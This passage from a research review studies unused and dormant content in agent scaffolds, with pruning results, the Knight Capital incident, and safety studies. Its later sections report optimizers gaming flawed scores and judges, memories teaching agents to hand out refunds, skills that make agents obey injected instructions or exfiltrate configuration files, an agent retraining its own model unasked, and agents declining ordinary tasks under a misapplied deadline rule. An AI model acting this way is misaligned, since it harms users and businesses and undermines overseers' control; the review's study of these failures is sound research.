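Wang and colleagues found that adapting the scaffold clearly helped in long games, where the agent has to work out unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback. They used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 25 public games scored by how efficiently an agent completes levels compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could keep notes, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools, skills and hooks (rules that run automatically after certain events). GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same conditions. Each scaffold adapted to a single game, so these gains don't show that the additions would help elsewhere.

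The researchers also counted how often the agents wrote each kind of component and then used it. These are averages per game:

| Component | Claude: written | Claude: used | GPT: written | GPT: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 11.4 | 131.5 | 19.6 | 197.1 |
| Skills | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| Lasting guide to the game | 4.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Notes on the current level | 13.0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
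| Hooks | 0.2 | not counted | 0.0 | not counted |

The agents ran each tool they wrote about ten times on average, although they may never have run some of them. Claude's skills look more like surplus. It saved skills 4.3 times per game but opened one only 2.0 times, so more than half of the saved versions went unopened. The unopened versions may still have been useful, because text that an agent has just written can stay in its context and influence it. Writing something down may also help the agent organise its next steps.

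### Unreached code, unused tools and wasted work

A log of tool calls can reveal an unused tool, but it can't show whether a frequently used one helps. Scaffold parts can be useless in at least three ways, each of which needs a different test:

| Kind of surplus | What it costs during a task | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that never runs | Almost nothing, and the model doesn't see it | Record which lines run |
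| A tool or skill that the agent never uses | The model may read its description at every step | Count its uses |
| A part that the agent uses without benefit | Extra steps as well as extra text | Remove it and compare the results |

*SHARP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of unused skills. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, had to read a library inventory and count the missing books by one author. Its scaffold supplied descriptions of 64 skills, along with instructions for version control and a file editor. When the researchers removed all three parts, the agent took the same steps and gave the same correct answer. Its first model call's input fell from 19,706 to 12,953 tokens, and the whole task used 32% fewer tokens.

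A part can be in constant use and still add nothing. One shopping agent had an instruction to look for cheaper alternatives. After filling the cart correctly, it made 26 more searches and looked up product details 26 more times, then kept the same five products. A usage count would have made the instruction look important, but without it the agent bought the same products at the same price and used 74% fewer tokens.

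### Pruning whole scaffolds

Gao and colleagues tested four scaffolds in five settings. They divided each scaffold by hand into parts that could be switched off separately, such as a tool with its instructions or a routine that summarises the history. They switched off one part at a time and ran the agent once on each of 30 to 50 development tasks.

The researchers kept the parts whose removal clearly hurt performance. They then removed the others in groups, starting with those whose removal seemed least likely to raise token use. They tested each smaller scaffold three times on separate tasks, using the same Qwen model throughout.

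For each setting except PaperQA2, the table shows a smaller version that scored about as well as the original or better. PaperQA2 had no such version, so its row shows the best pruned version.

| Scaffold and type of task | Parts removed | Score before and after | Tokens | Score with all parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, general questions | 24 of 27 | 29.4% → 35.0% | −27% | 14.4% |
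| LIFE-harness, retail service | 29 of 48 | 75.0% → 75.8% | −12% | Slightly above 75% |
| LIFE-harness, airline service | 17 of 44 | 83.3% → 83.3% | −16% | 78.3% |
| JIT agentfold, shopping | 9 of 23 | 76.1% → 76.0% | −42% | 62.3% |
| PaperQA2, scientific literature | 3 of 18 | 61.4% → 56.1% | −12% | 21.9% |

Picking these versions after seeing the scores makes pruning look a little better than it is. OpenHands's improvement was ten more successes in 180 attempts, which could be chance. But all eight of its partly pruned versions scored at least as high as the full scaffold, so the removed parts can't have mattered much for these tasks.

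The removed parts could matter for other tasks. Those removed from OpenHands include guidance on version control, pull requests, security and risk assessment. The benchmark asks the agent to answer questions, so the agent has little reason to use guidance on pull requests. That guidance might be essential when OpenHands edits a company's code. In the terms of the refund example, these parts may be dormant rather than inert, and some exist to prevent harm.

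LIFE-harness is the closest of the four to a self-optimized scaffold, because it comes from a method that adapts the software around a model to recurring failures. Its parts include checks on whether a booking qualifies for cancellation and reminders to state the exact refund. Removing all 44 airline parts reduced the number of successes by only three in 60 attempts, and the retail score rose slightly. The agent still had the company's written policy and its basic tools. Most of the accumulated patches therefore had little measurable benefit on new tasks of the same kind, at least with this model. The researchers didn't run the adaptation process themselves, so the experiment can't show how the unneeded parts were added.

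PaperQA2, which answers questions from scientific papers, has two parts that each seem to compensate when the other is missing, like rules 2 and 3 in the refund prompt. One is a tool for gathering evidence, and the other is a backup that gathers evidence automatically if the agent tries to answer without any. Removing either one alone did not clearly lower the score on the development tasks. When parts were removed in groups, the backup was removed first. The evidence tool was removed later, together with the workflow guidance and the tool for finishing a task, and the score fell from 52.6% to zero. Losing both ways of gathering evidence probably explains much of that drop.

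Even a useful part may go unused most of the time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, studied rules that maintainers had added to skill files. On requests designed to need a rule, adding it raised compliance by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 open models. But the researchers estimate that only about 25% of later changes to the relevant files needed the rule. For about one in five combinations of rule and model, the rule lengthened the prompt with no detectable gain, though the researchers drew only five answers per version and could have missed a small benefit.

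### Rising costs across 35 releases

Scaffolds can also come to use more tokens through ordinary development, without an optimizer. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, with the same model. Each release attempted 50 bug-fixing tasks twice. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, and the latest ones used nearly 668,000, or 71% more. The share of bugs fixed averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend.

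Competing products can also differ greatly in token use but only slightly in results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds on the same tasks, in which success rates differed by at most 8 points but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the increase in Qwen Code to an 8% longer initial prompt and 18% more turns per task. The agent resends the prompt and the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so the total amount of prompt text sent rises by a factor of 1.08 × 1.18, or about 1.27. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the total amount of conversation text sent rises by a factor of about 1.18², or 1.39. Both factors are well below 1.71. Longer tool outputs, or a few tasks that ran for very many turns, may account for the rest.

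The extra tokens weren't necessarily wasted. Developers added features that a bug-fixing benchmark doesn't measure, such as support for other languages in the interface. Releases with a larger share of new-feature code also tended to fix more bugs, although they used more tokens. The project's automated tests checked whether the software worked but not how many tokens it used, so they didn't discourage changes that increased token use.

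One release, version 0.5.0, deleted 817 lines that the researchers describe as unused, and they report that tokens per task fell from 517,000 to 450,000. Code that never runs uses no tokens, so any reduction must have had another cause, such as the removal of text from the prompt. Elsewhere the paper gives 561,000 tokens for the same version, which would be an increase.

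## What can make dormant content active?

Dormant content becomes active when there is a change in the cases the agent handles, the files it loads, the neighbouring rules, its tools or the model. In evolved programs, mutation or crossover can connect unused code to the output, but a dormant line in a prompt can start to affect the agent's behaviour without anyone editing it. The best-documented failure of this kind occurred in ordinary trading software, when disused code started running again and cost the firm over $460 million. In a recent case, a dormant rule in an agent's instructions became active, but it did no harm and a person had written it deliberately.

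### Five routes to activation

The refund assistant can illustrate each route. These examples are invented:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A case meets the rule's condition for the first time | A customer pays by gift card, so the assistant follows rule 6 and sends the refund to whatever account the customer names. |
| The agent opens a file or skill | A skill for damaged parcels contains an old line about refunding without checking the order. The line has no effect until a customer reports a damaged parcel. |
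| The developers replace the model | The old model ignored "if in doubt, ask a supervisor". The new one asks a supervisor in half of all conversations. |
| Someone deletes a rule that masked it | Another rule allows refunds only to the original means of payment, which overrides rule 6. An editor deletes it because the tests pass without it. |
| The agent gets a new tool | A rule tells the assistant to email the order history to anyone who asks. It can't do so until the developers connect an email tool. |

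The second route matters more as scaffolds load more of their text on demand. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how Claude Code's developers moved instructions on code review and verification out of the standing prompt and into skills. This keeps requests short, but a test that never calls for a code review won't load the review instructions, so it can't reveal a bad line in them.

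A new model may also respond too strongly to an old instruction. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models. If developers wrote emphatic instructions because an older model used a tool too rarely, these models may use it too often. Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". Such an instruction probably had some effect on the older model too, so the new model strengthens its effect rather than activating a dormant line.

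Masking is especially hard to detect by ablation. In the table's example, deleting rule 6 changes nothing because the masking rule overrides it, and deleting the masking rule changes nothing in tests with credit cards. The danger appears only in a gift-card conversation with the masking rule removed.

If a prompt contains two conflicting instructions and the model has been following one of them, deleting that one may lead it to follow the other. Real prompts contain such conflicts. When Anthropic examined its staff's use of Claude Code, it found single requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", though the model could generally work out what the user wanted.

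### Knight Capital's disused code

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, disused code in its order-routing software started running again. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

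The router received customers' "parent" orders and sent out "child" orders to fill them. An old function called Power Peg had once done this job, with a counter that told it to stop when the parent order was complete. Four events led to the failure:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers, where a flag in an order could still switch it on.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
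3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused Power Peg's flag to switch it on. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers.
4. On 1 August, orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers ran the new code, and the eighth ran Power Peg.

The eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While trying to stop this, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers. That made the problem worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and started running once the new code that had masked it was gone.

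Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Power Peg became more dangerous while it was dormant. The 2005 change broke it, but nobody noticed because nobody ran it for the next seven years. The unused node 6 in Miller's example also changed unnoticed. The SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the fault, and that a second check of the 2012 installation could have prevented the incident. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

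The Power Peg case is a precedent for dormant code becoming active, but not for such code accumulating in an automated search, because people, rather than an optimizer, wrote it to do a job and later chose to leave it in place.

### Six weeks of rules in one repository

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracks the rules in a private repository from 4 September to 15 October 2026. The repository held job applications, language-study notes and administrative deadlines, and three agent tools edited it daily under a shared set of rules. The owner's policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check whenever an agent made a mistake that could plausibly happen again. Agents needed approval to change the rules, but no automatic procedure retired old ones.

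The total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. The main file, AGENTS.md, which agents read at the start of every session, grew from 916 words to 3,543 by day 14. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a check that capped its size, and the file shrank to 1,927 words the same day. But rules moved into skill files and into rule files for individual folders, and the total peaked four days later. A manual clean-up on day 20 cut the total to 11,877 words, but by day 41 it had grown back to 15,122.

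After the cap, agents no longer read some of the rules in every session. Limiting the size of the main file can therefore increase the amount of text that an ordinary test never loads.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures. Adding or editing a written rule fixed 23 of them, code fixed 38, and correcting the affected document was enough for the other 57. Out-of-date documentation was the largest group, with 48 failures, although audits on a single day found 35 of those. A statement can be true when someone writes it and mislead an agent a week later because the files it describes have changed.

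### Replaying five past failures

To find out whether the fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five failures. For each one, there was a copy of the repository from just before the fix and another that differed only by including it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy, making 30 runs. The table shows how often the failure happened again:

| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
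|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in documents after adding a skill | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping uncommitted notes with a version-control command | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

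In three of the four tasks that the agent completed, the failure did not return even without the fix. Some fixes may therefore no longer be needed, but only the task with the reversed decision tests this properly. In the cover-letter task, both copies still contained a written ban on the dash, and no run tried the dangerous command, so the block was never tested. With only three runs, a failure that still happens 30% of the time would also be missed about a third of the time.

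A better model may explain the missing failures, which would fit with Anthropic removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models without a measurable loss on its coding tests. But the original failures involved different models, and the reconstructed tasks may have lacked whatever triggered them. In further replays, two older Sonnet models still wrote the forbidden dash in 2 of 12 letters. A check that looks useless with one model could therefore matter again if the owner switched to another.

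### A deadline rule and the wrong date

One of the repository's skills affected the estimation task by accident. It told agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential work on tools when a deadline was close. The copies contained deadlines from an old snapshot, but the agents read the current date, 19 October 2026, from the computer's clock. The deadlines therefore looked imminent. Sonnet 5.5 opened the skill and declined the estimation task in all six runs. It also declined the task about adding a skill in one run, for a total of 7 of 30 runs.

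Three of these refusals happened in runs without the fix being tested and four in runs with it, so the fixes don't explain them. The current date made the rule appear to apply, but the rule took effect only because the agent also opened the skill and followed it. Whether the agent did so depended on the model. On the same estimation task, Sonnet 4.5 did the work, Sonnet 5 declined in all six runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined in three of six.

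A person had put this rule in place on purpose, so it was not surplus left behind by an optimizer, and it did roughly what it was meant to do. It may already have taken effect in daily use. The agents were working in disposable copies, so the only loss was some experimental data. The case therefore supports only the narrow claim that a standing rule can change an agent's behaviour in a test because of a date the tester overlooked.

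Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends running future replays with an artificial clock. That would make the comparison fairer, but a clock fixed at one date would hide rules that take effect at another. A tester would have to run the same task on several dates to find those rules. Reading the files instead is unreliable. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted a wrong deadline in the documentation, automated audits found it in only three of nine attempts.

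An automatic safety check in the same repository also acted in a situation it wasn't meant for, blocking a harmless edit to a document because the accompanying text quoted a forbidden command. But deleting the check would have been risky, because it had blocked 13 of 19 commands that would have deleted whole folders.

### Moving an optimized prompt to another model

Researchers have measured the effect of model changes more often than that of the other routes because they want to know whether an optimized prompt can be reused. The answer depends partly on the comparison, since a prompt moved to a new model can beat that model's starting prompt and still do worse than one optimized for it.

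Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) made the first comparison in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They took the best optimized prompt from each of seven models and ran it unchanged on seven others. Accuracy on 559 chess puzzles rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had produced the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered accuracy on five of the other seven. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy on all seven others by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points. The smallest of these gains is one puzzle, so some of the changes across the 49 combinations may be due to chance.

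Other results are also mixed. *APO-DD* (2026), which covers systems that separate overlapping conversations in a chat, reports that some systems optimized for Qwen3.5 9B did worse on Gemma 4 12B than the unoptimized starting prompt. Shi and colleagues moved GRACE's prompts from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The prompts usually still helped, though generally less than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse than the starting prompt.

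Prompts transferred better from small Qwen models to larger ones. In the *p1* study, Gao and colleagues found that prompts optimized on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters also improved one with 30 billion. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports that ten prompts for creative tasks, evolved on an even smaller Qwen model, improved all six measures of diversity and novelty on two larger ones. Prompts moved to that small model from Llama and Mistral produced only about two thirds of the diversity gain of prompts evolved on it.

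A small drop in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts between models lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and about 90% of the answers stayed the same. On 400 questions, that means roughly 38 answers changed, with a net loss of about six correct ones.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, compared moved prompts with the best prompt they could find for the new model. These are results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

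| Prompt optimized for | Model that used it | Accuracy | With the model's own best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 92.27% | 98.37% |
| GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.70% | 79.47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | 96.95% | 99.39% |

These gaps show how much performance a developer gives up by reusing a prompt, not that the prompt did harm. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts moved from three image-reading models to a fourth also did worse than the fourth model's own best prompt. But they scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt that another optimizer had written specifically for that model.

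*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably between models, while rules about output structure and formatting specific to one provider need adapting.

These comparisons score whole prompts, so they cannot show that a dormant line became active. A lower score may mean only that useful instructions stopped helping. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) comes closer. It shortened the worked examples in prompts to the minimum that one model needed, then tested the shortened prompts on five other models. They usually worked, but one prompt shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five. The removed text was apparently unnecessary for Qwen but necessary for the others, so the text that began to matter in this case was useful rather than harmful.

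### Model upgrades without a new test

Even an ordinary model upgrade can change results when the prompt stays the same. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the share of an older model's correct judgements about search results that a newer version got wrong. This loss was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but 22.6% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.0. One of the two prompts tested led to much larger losses than the other in nearly all model families, so the loss depends on the prompt as well as the model.

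Developers rarely record a check for such losses. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined 5,139 code changes that appeared to move applications off retired models. Only 8% changed a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned a test suite. These figures are rough because about 38% of a manually checked sample were not real migrations, and developers may test without mentioning it. Kim also estimates that 82% of the real migrations happened after the provider had shut down the old model, when developers could no longer compare the two models on the same prompt.

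## Has accumulated content made agents unsafe?

Dormant content that becomes active is a safety problem only if it does harm. Several studies found that agents become less safe as they collect instructions, memories, skills and tools. But in the clearest cases, the harmful content had raised a score, belonged to a useful change, or came from an attacker. We found no experiment that tracks a line with no benefit of its own through optimization to a later unsafe act, though one may exist.

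The cause matters because each one calls for a different remedy. In these invented examples, the refund assistant ends up giving money away for four different reasons:

| Cause | Example | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The content raised the score | The grader rewards happy customers, so the optimizer adds "offer a refund to anyone who complains". | A better grader |
| A useful change had a side effect | "Do what the message asks" fixes several failures, but the assistant then obeys an instruction in a forwarded email. | Tests in which the assistant should not obey |
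| An attacker planted it | A fraudster sends in fake feedback that praises large refunds. | Control over who supplies feedback |
| It was a hitchhiker | Rule 6, on gift cards, arrives in the same revision as the 30-day limit. | A test of that rule with a gift-card customer |

### Instructions that game the score

Optimizers can write harmful instructions because the score rewards them. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores:

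- In a multiple-choice quiz, half the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded the model for following the hint.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the score rewarded the model for agreeing, but only with users whose history showed that they trusted AI uncritically.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to point out possible flaws in its own answer, but doing so could lead the grader to mark the answer down.

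Prompts that frequently made the model exploit the flaw usually described the trick in plain language. When Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete those passages, the exploits became less common and the answers improved by the standard they actually cared about. This is good evidence that the deleted instructions caused much of the harm.

The same prompts contained a lot of surplus text. In all three tasks, the researchers could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward. The shorter prompts still described the trick, so the harmful instructions were among the parts that contributed to the reward.

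Some less obvious lines still caused trouble after the main instruction was gone. One prompt still told the model to use technical jargon, and the model used it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another described the model as a logic engine working with a grading script, which made it copy the script's answer more often. These lines could be hitchhikers that arrived with the main instruction, but they also fit the strategy it described, so they may have raised the score themselves.

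Two rules can also be harmful only in combination. In an earlier version of the word puzzle, some prompts told the model never to use a weak link between words and always to make the chain three words long. When it couldn't do both, it typically used a weak link without mentioning that it was weak. Someone reviewing the rules separately could easily have approved both.

These experiments show what an optimizer can do with a flawed score, but not how often optimizers exploit such scores in practice. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks that were easy to exploit. In most runs they also told the rewriting model to look for exploits, because the models seemed unlikely to suggest them otherwise.

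*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes optimization loops in working systems that review contracts and code, with another language model as the judge. One optimizer found that the judge favored certain terms and wrapped every explanation in boilerplate containing them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. The boilerplate was useless to anyone reading the contract review, but the judge rewarded it, so it was not a hitchhiker.

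In another case, the agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, but the contract had been wrongly labeled as fine. The optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt to match the label. This damage came from a deletion, so a shorter prompt is not necessarily safer. Both incidents made the reviews worse, but Wahi doesn't report that either led to an unsafe action. The evidence is one engineer's account of his own system, and most of its test suites had fewer than 20 cases.

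### Safety before and after prompt optimization

A more direct test measures how often a model complies with harmful requests before and after prompt optimization. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, did this with GPT-4.1 and the optimizer TextGrad. They started with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", optimized it on 100 harmful requests, and tested the result on 300 others.

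With honest feedback, the change in compliance with harmful requests depended on the score used. When the score measured general helpfulness, the model complied with 7% of harmful requests at the start and at most 5% afterwards. Although the optimizer's only goal was helpfulness, it had added instructions to refuse such requests after seeing the first batch. With two other scores, which separated usefulness more strictly from safety, compliance with harmful requests rose by 16 and 18 percentage points.

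The study found that ordinary optimization can make a prompt less safe without any tampering. But the figures are probably higher than a typical user would see. Each comes from the worst of up to 50 steps, and choosing the worst step tends to pick out unlucky measurements. All the training requests were also harmful, whereas most real customers ask for ordinary things. Because the researchers compared whole prompts, we can't tell from the figures which lines weakened the refusals.

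### Memories of what earned good ratings

An agent can learn to game a score from its memory, even if nobody rewrites its prompt. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for unintended harmful change in an agent that modifies its own model, memory, tools or workflow, and they found examples in all four.

For one experiment on agent memory, researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of rated past actions followed by a new request. In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy and the agent refunded their latest order. Its memory showed that refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy only 2%. In another, a person had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

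Without the memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe response. With it, they gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average, counting actions that harmed the business as well as the user. The rate varied greatly between models. In one of three runs, the automated judge marked 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses as unsafe, compared with 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The histories in this experiment made the bad lesson very obvious. In a more natural version, Qwen2.5 72B built its own memory over 100 simulated customer conversations, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly collapsed at conversation 60. The logs recorded that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

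This case comes close to tracing later harm to one stored experience, but the agent relied on that experience because of its high rating, so the experience was not a hitchhiker.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case experiment with 11 newer models. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across those models:

| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety instruction |
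|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The main effect appeared again, but not in every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the three conditions. The sales results are harder to interpret because many of the newer models behaved unsafely there even without a memory.

The safety instruction helped only partly, and its effect varied widely. In sales, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe responses from 90% to zero but raised Kimi K2's from 80% to 100%. Each figure covers ten cases, so small differences mean little. Shao and colleagues had also lowered the average unsafe rate, from 71.8% to 51.4%, by telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules. The two studies come from the same laboratory and share several authors, so the second is not an independent replication.

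### Useful memories and workflows that weaken refusals

Accumulated content can also make an agent less safe without any reward for unsafe behaviour. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that summarises strategies from its earlier attempts and uses them on later tasks. After three rounds on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, it fixed 60% of a sample of 50 bugs, up from 46%. The researchers then gave it requests for malicious code, and it refused far fewer than it had without the summaries.

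They found a similar side effect when a program called AFlow optimized an agent's workflow. The agent originally wrote one answer to each programming task. After 20 rounds of optimization, it wrote three, and a final step chose one. Accuracy on validation tasks rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the agent again refused fewer malicious requests.

| Measure | Before | After | After, with a safety instruction |
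|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The final step in the workflow, called an ensemble, tended to choose the more detailed answer. In one example, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages simulating that communication.

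A rough calculation suggests how this could cut refusals so sharply. Suppose each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the final step picks an answer that isn't a refusal whenever it has one. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

That is close to the measured 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that a workflow can become less safe even if no step in it becomes more likely to do harm. The optimizer kept the ensemble because it improved accuracy, so a search for unused parts wouldn't find it.

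Hitchhikers could more easily have contributed to the memory result. The stored strategies were useful as a whole, but some may have been useless, and a useless one could have weakened the refusals. We can't tell, because the experiment compared the full set of strategies with none. We also can't tell whether the refusals weakened because of the strategies' content or because the prompt contained a lot of coding advice. The safety instruction did not reduce the agent's success on the 50 bugs, so at least some of the harm could be removed without losing the benefit.

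Accurate memories can still have unsafe effects. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes work in which true facts about a user made a harmful request look more legitimate. Shao and colleagues also gave two models about 1,300 records of earlier plans and assigned them 30 tasks with broken tools. Each model invented a result in three more tasks with the records than without them, a difference too small to rule out chance.

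### Saved tools with hidden flaws

The tool experiments come closer to the idea of dormant content. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent might write and save a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. In the second, it might receive an archive containing a file path that points outside the folder, which could let an attacker overwrite a system file.

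Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about half of these cases the saved tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary safety check.

A flawed archive tool works normally on ordinary files, and the flaw takes effect only on dangerous ones. The flaw is a missing check, so deleting every unnecessary line from the tool would not fix it.

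The experiments also don't show how much harm comes from saving tools, because an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might make the same mistake. In the repeat with newer models, Liu and colleagues report unsafe rates of zero before agents could evolve and 24% to 56% afterwards. But they counted a case as unsafe only if the agent reused a saved tool, so the first figure had to be zero.

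A reminder to treat saved tools with caution had mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe rate fell from 56% to 16%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 40%, and Kimi K2's rose from 40% to 52%. With 25 cases per model, Kimi K2's increase amounts to three cases.

### Lessons learned too broadly

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that harmless use can leave dangerous text behind, in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*. They studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that handles files, email and messages. Such agents are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read.

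The experiment had two phases:

1. The user asked the agent to read a document and complete the task described in it. If the agent did everything, the user thanked it. A program called MetaClaw then wrote reusable skills based on these conversations.
2. The user asked only for a report or summary of a new document. An attacker had added a task to that document, and the researchers checked whether the agent carried it out.

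Although no attacker influenced the first phase, the new skills raised the average success rate of attacks by 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 4.7% to 53.5% after only 12 practice conversations. In the library linked to the largest increase, one skill's procedure for files containing instructions was to "execute each instruction exactly once", with no step for checking whether the user had asked for this.

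Wang and colleagues tested the cause by adding more practice conversations for Qwen3.8 27B. When the extra documents contained no embedded task, the attack rate hardly changed, going from 35.8% to 35.0%. When the documents contained an embedded task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone, the rate fell to 5.8%. The agent needed examples of when not to act, which fits Anthropic's warning about one-sided tests.

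This experiment has most of the features of dormant content that later does harm. The skill didn't mention permission, which made no difference during practice because the user always gave it. The omission mattered only when a request came without permission. But the skill was also useful, so a check for useless lines would probably have kept it. It stated the lesson that the user's praise had rewarded, and with the new skills GPT-OSS-120B completed 100% of authorised tasks, up from 90%.

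Similar side effects can occur in a model's weights, where there is no line of text to inspect or delete. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on user feedback instead of writing skills for it, attack success also rose by 3.0 to 39.3 points. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that had to fix an application's wrong answers. Without being told to, the agent retrained the model that powered both the application and itself. Irregular also showed that training started by an agent could remove a refusal the model had learned.

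### Content planted by attackers

Attackers can do more damage than honest mistakes because they choose content for its harmful effect. Zhao and colleagues found that manipulated feedback could raise the success rate of harmful requests by up to 48 percentage points. A weaker attack, which needed no access to the scoring system, raised it by 23 points. Marking the untrusted parts of the input for the optimizer cut this increase to 7 points.

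Agents also bring in harmful code from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. It refused 69.0% when instructed to assess safety first. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test, a similar reminder reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate for malicious projects from 86% to 3%, but Kimi K2 still accepted 87%.

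Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, followed planted content more closely than the other studies. They gave agents 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Each sequence alternated between malicious tasks and related harmless ones, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the agent's saved skills carried over between tasks, so the researchers could see whether the agent wrote an unsafe procedure into a skill, whether it retrieved that skill in a later task, and whether it then did harm.

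In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add an automatic step that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup for a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends that person's files to the outside address too. Without the skill, it would have handled the same request safely.

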